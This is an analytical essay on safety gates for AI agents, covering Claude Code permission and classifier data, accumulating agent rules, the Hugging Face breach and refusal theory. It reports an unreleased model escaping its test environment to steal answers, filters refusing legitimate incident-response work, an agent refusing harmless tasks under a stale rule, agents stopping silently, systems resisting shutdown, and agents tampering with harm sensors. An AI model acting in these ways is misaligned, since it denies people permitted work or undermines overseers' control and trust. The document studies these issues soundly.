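Before Claude Code, a programming agent, used a classifier by default, it stopped and asked the user before running many commands. Users approved 93% of these requests according to figures that Anthropic published in March 2026, close to the 97% in its later figures. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But in Anthropic's study with paid testers, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each extra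 request may therefore make the others less useful. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may pay more attention to plans because plans come up less often, or they may have more opinions about them.

Many users removed the requests altogether. Anthropic found that:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.
- 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.
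- 48% of active command-line users had written rules that allowed any shell command, or had the same effect in practice.

A gate protects only the sessions in which it is switched on. If users bypass it in a share b of sessions, and it catches a share k of dangerous actions in the rest, it catches

(1 − b) × k

of them overall, provided that dangerous actions are equally common in both. With b = 25%, even a flawless human reviewer would catch only 75%. Claude Code's classifier, with its 17% miss rate, would catch 83% if everyone kept it on. An imperfect gate can therefore prevent more harm than a perfect one that people switch off. The comparison is rough, because the miss rate comes from a small sample and some users may bypass the checks only where little can go wrong.

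The benefit also depends on what users would otherwise have done. Anthropic says the classifier is a substantial improvement for someone who skips all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Of those that used the classifier, 2.4% did. This fits the view that fewer, better-chosen stops are safer, but an AI model graded the harm, and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making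 the classifier the default.

### Rules that pile up

Gates can also become stricter over time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied a personal collection of documents and scripts that three AI agent tools edited every day. After each mistake that might happen again, the researcher added a written rule or an automatic check. In six weeks, the written rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122, even though a manual clean-up had cut them by about a third.

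Nothing in the system removed rules that the agents no longer needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures, each with and without its fix. A newer model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure never occurred, even without the fix. Some of those three fixes may still be useful. In one case, an older written rule applied in both conditions, and in another, the model never reached the command that the check would have blocked. Three attempts per condition could also have missed rare failures.

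In the fifth task, an old rule stopped harmless work. The rule required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline was close. The replay used an old copy of the documents, but the agent read the current date from the computer, so the deadlines looked imminent. The newer model followed the rule as written and declined the task in all six runs, but it was acting on misleading information.

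A separate check blocked dangerous shell commands, including all four attempts to overwrite the files' shared history. But it searched for forbidden text regardless of how the agent was using it, so it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. The same false block happened again weeks later.

Testing old rules can be quick and cheap. The 30 runs in the main replay together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. A company could repeat such tests whenever it changes models and remove rules that no longer make a difference, though it would need many more runs before removing a check against a rare disaster.

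### Switching to a less guarded system

In July 2026, a larger false block of the same kind affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After an AI agent broke into its systems, its security team wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading models from commercial providers. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

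The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. With its help, they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen passwords and other attack data inside the company. Hugging Face's post does not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

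The false block did limited damage because Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself. A smaller company under attack might have had no alternative. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, which would give them a fallback if another company's system blocks them.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble, and that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, and noted that his business is built around open-source AI.

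The incident is poor evidence for removing safeguards in general. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test, with its guardrails turned off. Willison (2026) explained that it broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The break-in resulted from weak restrictions on that model, although strict restrictions on other models did slow the response. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

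A block prevents less harm when a substitute is available. If 80% of the attackers whom a filter blocks can get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter prevents only a fifth of the harm it appears to prevent. Defenders can switch too, but they lose time. Once users leave, the provider can no longer detect those who turn out to be dangerous. But running a large model takes money and expertise, so a filter may still stop the many attackers who have neither.

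### What developers say about refusing

Two leading developers have rejected the idea that a refusal is automatically safe. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants them to behave. It treats the risk of being too cautious as just as real as the risk of causing harm, and says that failing to help usually has drawbacks, even when it is justified. It also contains a short list of actions that Claude must never take. Claude can always obey that list by refusing, like the agent that never pays anyone, but the constitution adds that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects.

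Claude's constitution says that if Claude cannot find an acceptable way to do a task, it should say so instead of getting around a safeguard. An agent in that position can stop openly and explain what it would need to continue.

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully with a risky request or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. That works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, because the model has to guess the user's purpose. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, which rewards answers for being as helpful as possible within the safety rules. A model can then explain a topic in general terms but leave out the details that would help someone cause harm.

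OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was more helpful overall than its older o3 model and safer on requests with a possible harmful use. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the new method, but OpenAI's controlled experiments had similar results. These results all come from the company's own tests. Partial answers could also still help an attacker who collects many of them.

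Judging the answer instead of the request might have worked better for Hugging Face. Its requests were full of attack commands, but it wanted a timeline and a list of stolen passwords to replace, neither of which would help an attacker much. The method is harder to apply to agents, because many actions cannot be partly completed, and sending a forger even half a payment would still be a loss. However, the payments agent could prepare the transfer, list the suspicious details and leave the clerk to send it, which would save more time than simply refusing.

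### Is the gate to blame?

People who favour strict gates reasonably reply to these complaints that a stop is usually visible, so someone can correct it, while a wrong action can go unnoticed for months. Suppose a forger sends the payments company a £4,200 invoice every week, and the company checks its accounts every 13 weeks. If the gate passes every forged invoice, the company loses £54,600 before anyone notices. If the gate instead blocks genuine payments at a cost of £300 a day, suppliers will probably complain within a few days, and the company will lose perhaps £1,000.

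Bainbridge's work supports this reply. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control the process. She also recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Hugging Face learned at once that the filters had blocked its requests and found another way to do the work. If a model had instead given it a wrong timeline with no sign of an error, the team might have left the intruder's stolen passwords active.

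The reply also argues that pressure to loosen a gate is a failure of governance. If employees wedge open a fire door because it slows them down, the company should keep the door, decide who may open it and when, and address the reasons people keep going through it. With agents, managers would control who can bypass the gate, require a reason and review each case. Some of Claude Code's rules already work partly this way. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

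This reply is strongest when people can see that the system has stopped and the fallback works, but neither is guaranteed. Some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests stopped without reporting it, and a supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice does little good if the only clerk who knew how to pay invoices by hand has left.

Once people predictably switch off the gate, it also can't be judged separately from its governance. A designer who knows that a quarter of sessions start without any checks cannot fairly test the gate only in the other three quarters, because dangerous actions still happen in the unchecked sessions, whoever is at fault. The payments company could record whether, after each false block, the agent found another way, the clerk resolved it, or somebody switched off the gate. A count of forged invoices paid would not show this. If switching off the gate becomes common, the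 company needs to reduce the number of false blocks or restrict who can switch it off.

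## Does the argument hold for much more capable AI?

A clerk can check a payments agent's work because the clerk understands invoices. A much more capable AI might propose actions that nobody understands well enough to check, and some of its mistakes could be irreversible. Since 2008, researchers have proved several theorems about machines that avoid serious errors by stopping or asking for help, and none of them requires the machine to be weak. But each theorem assumes that something safe happens when the machine stops. In most, a trustworthy mentor takes over, and such a mentor is harder to find once the machine can do things that no person can.

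### A learner that stops at most seven times

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a learner that may decline to answer but may not be wrong. It starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is correct. In each round it receives a case and either answers or outputs "I don't know". It must meet two conditions:

- With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives is within ε of the correct one.
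- The total number of "I don't know" outputs never exceeds a bound B(ε, δ), ideally one that grows only moderately with the difficulty of the problem.

After each "I don't know", the learner receives the correct answer, or a noisy measurement of it. It receives no feedback on the answers it gives.

If the list is finite and there is no noise, the learner can meet both conditions by answering only when all remaining hypotheses agree, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy. When the hypotheses disagree, it stops, receives the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that got the case wrong.

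Suppose a director must sign all payments of at least a certain amount, and the payments agent has eight hypotheses about that limit, one for each whole number of thousands from £1,000 to £8,000. If the true limit is £8,000 and invoices arrive for £1,500, £2,500 and so on up to £7,500, the agent stops seven times and removes one hypothesis each time. It can never stop an eighth time, because every stop removes at least one hypothesis and the correct one always stays. For a list of |H| hypotheses, the maximum number of stops is |H| − 1. Invoices for £4,500, £6,500 and £7,500, in that order, would identify the limit in only three stops. The agent can handle invoices for £900 or £9,000 from the start, because all eight hypotheses agree about them.

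An agent that stops seven times in 1,000 invoices has a coverage of 99.3%, and coverage approaches 100% as more invoices arrive. The bound limits the number of stops but not their timing, so the seventh could come after ten years without one, when nobody remembers who is supposed to respond.

The guarantee also fails if the correct rule is not on the list. If the director has to sign every foreign payment, whatever the amount, the agent could narrow its list to one wrong rule and apply it with complete confidence. It might never discover the mistake, because it learns the right answer only when it stops.

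A more complicated rule can require far more stops. Suppose a payment is allowed only if it meets every condition on a hidden list, drawn from 40 possible conditions. Li and colleagues note that a learner can guess "not allowed" whenever it is unsure and make at most 41 mistakes, provided that someone corrects each one. All of those mistakes are false blocks. A learner that must be certain before it allows or refuses a payment may need to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million. The need to be certain about refusals causes this difference. A company whose suppliers complain promptly could therefore do much better with a gate that refuses when in doubt and learns from the complaints.

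Noise adds to the cost as well. To estimate a single unknown probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, the learner needs up to

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

stops. With δ = 5%, that is 738 stops for an accuracy of five percentage points and 18,445 for one percentage point.

In this framework, stopping does no harm and someone always knows the answer. But stopping is dangerous for a car on a fast road, and there may be nobody who knows the answer when a system works on problems beyond human ability.

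### Deferring to a mentor when the worst case looks bad

An agent that learns only by trying things cannot avoid irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has seen nothing that shows which is which. If it tries neither, it gives up the high reward, and if it picks one at random, it risks being stuck with the low one. The agent needs information from outside, which a mentor can supply.

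Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent around this approach. At each step, the agent:

1. Assigns a probability to each of its models of the world, based on everything it has observed.
2. Makes a shortlist of the most probable models, adding them in order until the list covers a share β of the total probability.
3. Finds the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst model on the shortlist.
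4. Picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates what the mentor would achieve. If the estimate beats its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the agent's models, and that real rewards always exceed some positive amount. They then prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If heads earns 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

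Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model more than against the true one until E actually happens. If the shortlist is long enough to include it, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

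(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the altered model divided by w.

The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, which is an advantage with a system that could fail in unfamiliar ways. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the bound for an agent with β = 99% is 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, β must be 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because the agent then starts with more confidence in the true model.

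The theorem also covers harmless events. A pessimistic payments agent would probably never be the first to pay a forged invoice, but it might never be the first to pay in euros either. If its prior favours simple models, as many priors do, the bound is tighter for a simple event like a payment in euros than for an elaborate fraud. The mentor therefore has to do every useful new thing first, and the agent could not use its greater ability to do good things that have never been done before.

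The mentor does not have to be skilled but must not cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter distinguish this from relying on a person to watch the agent and intervene. People might never cause a complicated disaster by accident, yet still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. An engineer could therefore be a safe mentor for a highly capable agent but a poor evaluator of its proposals.

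When the agent defers, the system keeps working as long as the mentor responds. Deferrals eventually become rare, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long that takes. They show that caution and good performance are compatible in principle, but acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models.

### What an agent must ask before an irreversible mistake

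Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent has to ask. In their model, μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks compound quickly over many steps. A 99.99% chance of safety at each step gives only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's own. The agent never observes the risks, and its only feedback is what the mentor would do, which it gets only when it asks.

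Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that for some perfectly safe mentors, an agent that does not keep asking is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe.

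The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never receive any advice, and the agent has to guess in each of them. About 450,000 decisions will be wrong. With the construction's steepness constant set to 1, each wrong decision carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

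e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25),

or one in 77,000. The mentor's chance is 100%.

That mentor follows an arbitrary pattern that nobody could learn from a limited number of examples. The second theorem is positive and requires a mentor whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class. One standard measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If this number is finite and situations cannot cluster too tightly in one place, the agent's total regret and its rate of asking both fall to zero as the number of steps grows. A related measure, the Littlestone dimension, covers situations that an adversary chooses freely.

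The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but it asks the mentor for help whenever the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor has recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could still be useless, like the agent that never pays anyone. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore add ordinary rewards and prove that an agent can earn nearly as much as its mentor on average while asking questions less and less often, even though some errors are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. The comparison is demanding because the agent and the mentor start from the same point and each faces the results of its own choices, so an agent that has entered "Hell" gets no credit for behaving well there.

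The rate of asking may fall extremely slowly, though. Ignoring constant factors, the 2025 bound on that rate is

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows what this means.

| Dimensions | Bound after a million decisions | Growth in decisions needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |
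| 100 | 93% | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask much less often. The paper also suggests that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking. But with 100 dimensions, the theorem alone doesn't guarantee the agent more than minimal independence on any realistic timescale, and a general-purpose AI might need many more dimensions.

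The agent must also measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They also want to study cautious learning without a mentor, since one may not always be available.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. Their advice would be not to deploy an AI to manage something no person has ever managed safely, such as a new kind of industrial process on a global scale.

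### Blocking actions whose harm cannot be ruled out

A gate can also work without a mentor if it can put an upper limit on the probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the gate uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, it cannot underestimate the true risk. The gate can ignore the theories that the evidence makes least plausible.

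Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they predict that an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm, respectively. The gate blocks any action with a risk above 1%. A theory counts only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more plausible theories, where α is a setting.

| Theories the gate considers | Estimated risk | Result |
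|---|---|---|
| Only the most plausible (α = 0.2) | 0.1% | Passes |
| All three, averaged | 0.87% | Passes |
| The two most plausible, worst case (α = 0.05) | 2% | Blocks |
| All three, worst case (α = 0.005) | 60% | Blocks |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case estimate is never below the true risk of any action at any step. This holds even if the agent's behaviour changes the data it receives. A second bound, for independent observations from an unchanging source, holds after some finite number of observations. The theorem does not specify how many, so an operator would not know when the protection began.

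The gates were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An arm that paid out too much caused an explosion and ended the episode, which represented cases where profit conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes at each setting, gates with α close to zero rejected almost all actions, and the agents rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the gates rejected few actions and the agents died often.

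Even a gate given the true risks allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per action. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within the 25-step maximum would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A per-action limit does not by itself limit the lifetime risk of a system that acts millions of times.

Availability may not improve with time either. The agent can rule out an alarming theory only if it can check the theory's predictions. If the theory concerns an action that the gate always blocks, the agent may never see evidence against it, and the false block could be permanent. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but then the agent would again need a mentor.

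A highly capable agent might also tamper with the evidence the gate relies on. Suppose the system records harm with a sensor, and the agent learns to disable the sensor. The theory "the sensor shows harm" then fits the data as well as the theory "harm occurred", or better. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sufficiently cautious gate keeps both theories until the first act of tampering. If tampering itself counts as harm under the second theory, the gate can block that first act. They leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

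### A gate with no stake in the outcome

These theorems all assume that the agent follows its instructions to stop or ask. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that current systems sometimes resist shutdown, and arguments that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. An evaluator with goals of its own could be just as dangerous, because it could report a low risk for any action that served those goals.

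The 2026 paper's answer is an evaluator that makes predictions but does not pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, partly as a research tool for building superintelligent AI more safely. In the 2026 paper, a Predictor estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. During training, it is not rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Separate code, which people can audit, uses the Predictor's estimates to decide whether to allow an action.

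The gate blocks an action if the log-odds of harm from acting exceed the log-odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set threshold, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If acting has a 2% risk and abstaining has a 1% risk, the excess is about 0.70. If acting has a 10% risk and abstaining has a 30% risk, as might be true for a car stopped on a railway crossing, the excess is about −1.35, and any threshold of zero or more allows the action. This improves on the 2024 gate, which used only the risk of acting. But the gate counts only the kinds of harm its designers have specified, so a supplier's unpaid invoice would not count unless they included it. When the gate blocks an action, it can trigger a fallback, which the designers still have to make safe.

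The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To cause a serious disaster, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 20 particular errors, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. The theorem's argument is more general, but it also depends on dangerous combinations of errors being rare and on training not favouring them. As with correlated checks, multiplying the probabilities would be invalid if a shared blind spot caused several of the errors.

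Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. They also measure safety against the best conclusions the available data support, so the theorem gives no protection from dangers the data do not reveal. One essential step, separating facts from claims people make, is specified only as a list of requirements, without a working algorithm. The theorem is therefore a reason to pursue this design, but not evidence that a finished system would be safe. Bengio and colleagues also do not estimate how often such a gate would abstain.

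Some limits apply to every gate, however capable its evaluator. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will run forever, so no guard can perfectly enforce the rule "never write a program that runs forever". A guard that lets none of these programs through must also block infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, its designers could list them as exceptions and get a perfect guard, which is impossible.

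This result does not show how common false blocks would be, because infinitely many wrongly blocked outputs could still be a tiny share of those that people request. Designers can also change the rule. "Never write a program that runs for more than a million steps" is decidable, because a guard can run the program for a million steps and check whether it has stopped. That rule deliberately blocks some useful long-running programs, so the lost availability comes from the policy rather than from the guard's errors.

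### An agent that froze

So far, a stop has meant that an agent does not take a particular action. A system can also lose the ability to change, and the Axionic project reported such a case in a simulation of agents that modify their own rules. According to morningstar-daemon's notes on *Axionic Agency VI.5*, every proposed change had to respect three constraints:

- Every action must trace back to the agent's own evaluation.
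- The agent may not weaken or bypass the constraints.
- The agent may not hand control of its actions to another process.

The project compared two kinds of agent. The control treated the constraints as its own obligations, while the "simulator" only searched for changes that would pass the checks. The prediction was that the simulator would eventually break a constraint or need more and more effort to comply. An adversary tried many small changes to find weak points, first building up pressure and then attempting the smallest change that might cause a failure.

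Most runs froze, meaning that the checks rejected every proposed change that was more than cosmetic. The control froze in every run. Simulators sometimes changed themselves a great deal, but only in runs where the control had already frozen. No agent broke a constraint, and the burden of compliance did not surge. According to the notes, every freeze had the same cause. As the agents changed, fewer and fewer further changes would have kept their decisions traceable and open to evaluation, until no such changes remained.

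The freezing also left unanswered the project's original question of whether an agent could fake accountability indefinitely, because the room for change ran out before faking it became difficult.

A frozen agent can still act. A frozen payments agent, for example, would keep paying invoices under its existing rules, so it would not be in a lapse, and its availability could be 100%. It would run into trouble when the bank introduced a new account format that it could not accept. As the world changes, an agent that cannot change gradually becomes less useful, and its old rules might eventually become unsafe.

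The notes conclude that safety, agency and continued growth cannot all be maximized at once under strict accountability. The evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. The experiment used a toy model with a finite set of possible changes, so some runs could have frozen because they ran out of options. The project had a separate category for runs that froze for that reason and put none there, but it had designed both the categories and the constraints. The notes defend this limit on the grounds that real systems also restrict changes to a limited set, through certification and similar procedures. Repeating the runs with looser constraints would show how much of the freezing the constraints caused.

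The project suggests three ways out of a freeze: checking only a sample of changes, delegating some evaluations in a form that the agent can revoke, or accepting a general proof instead of tracing each decision. Each would give up some accountability or make verification harder. In an ordinary company, people outside the agent can end a freeze more simply by replacing the agent or rewriting its rules, so a freeze is permanent only if nobody outside can do either.

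### When stopping would itself be a catastrophe

A permanent halt could be among the worst possible outcomes for a whole civilisation. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The paper lists permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In that case, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity might collapse and never recover, collapse repeatedly, or level off.

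The last possibility resembles the frozen agents, but the connection is an inference. Bostrom wrote more than a decade before the experiment, and morningstar-daemon does not discuss the fate of civilisations in the notes on it. A frozen AI would lead to permanent stagnation only if at least three more things were true: further progress depended on that AI, nobody could repair or replace it, and people could not resume the work themselves. If any of these is false, the freeze is a delay. A ten-year delay could lead to many deaths, for example by holding back medical research, but it would not destroy humanity's long-term potential.

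*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to think that people could lose the ability to resume the work when an AI stops. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind competitors that let AI decide. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over. The paper concludes that this could lead to an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence".

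They are concerned with who controls society, not with machines that stop when uncertain. But if they are right, growing reliance on AI would also weaken the case for stopping, because it raises C, the cost of a stop in the payments formula. If C starts at 9 and grows by 20% a year while H stays at 99, C reaches H after a little more than 13 years, and from then on stopping is never the safer choice.

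Reliance also affects the mentor theorems in a way the papers do not discuss. In all of them, a successful agent asks for help less and less often. A human mentor therefore gets less practice, which Bainbridge identified as a cause of lost skill. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes, so their guarantees do not cover a mentor who gets worse. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, but they only guarantee that the agent will match the mentor's current performance. The safety theorem offers no protection when the agent defers to a mentor who has become careless enough to cause a catastrophe.

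Kulveit and colleagues support their claims mainly with economic reasoning, not with measurements of how quickly reliance is growing. They respond to the objection that people would notice the danger and coordinate by arguing that the pressures reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the governments that might restrain them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

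Competition may not always work against caution, however. A company that pays for its own AI's mistakes, and so loses £4,200 to every forger, has a good reason to keep its gate. The pressure to remove gates is greatest when other people pay for the AI's wrong actions but the company pays when it stops. Liability laws could change who pays. Governments could also require essential services to keep enough trained people to run without AI, and to prove it by switching the AI off for a day each year. This would be expensive and would look wasteful in years when the AI worked, but it would show whether the services could still run without AI before an emergency forced them to.
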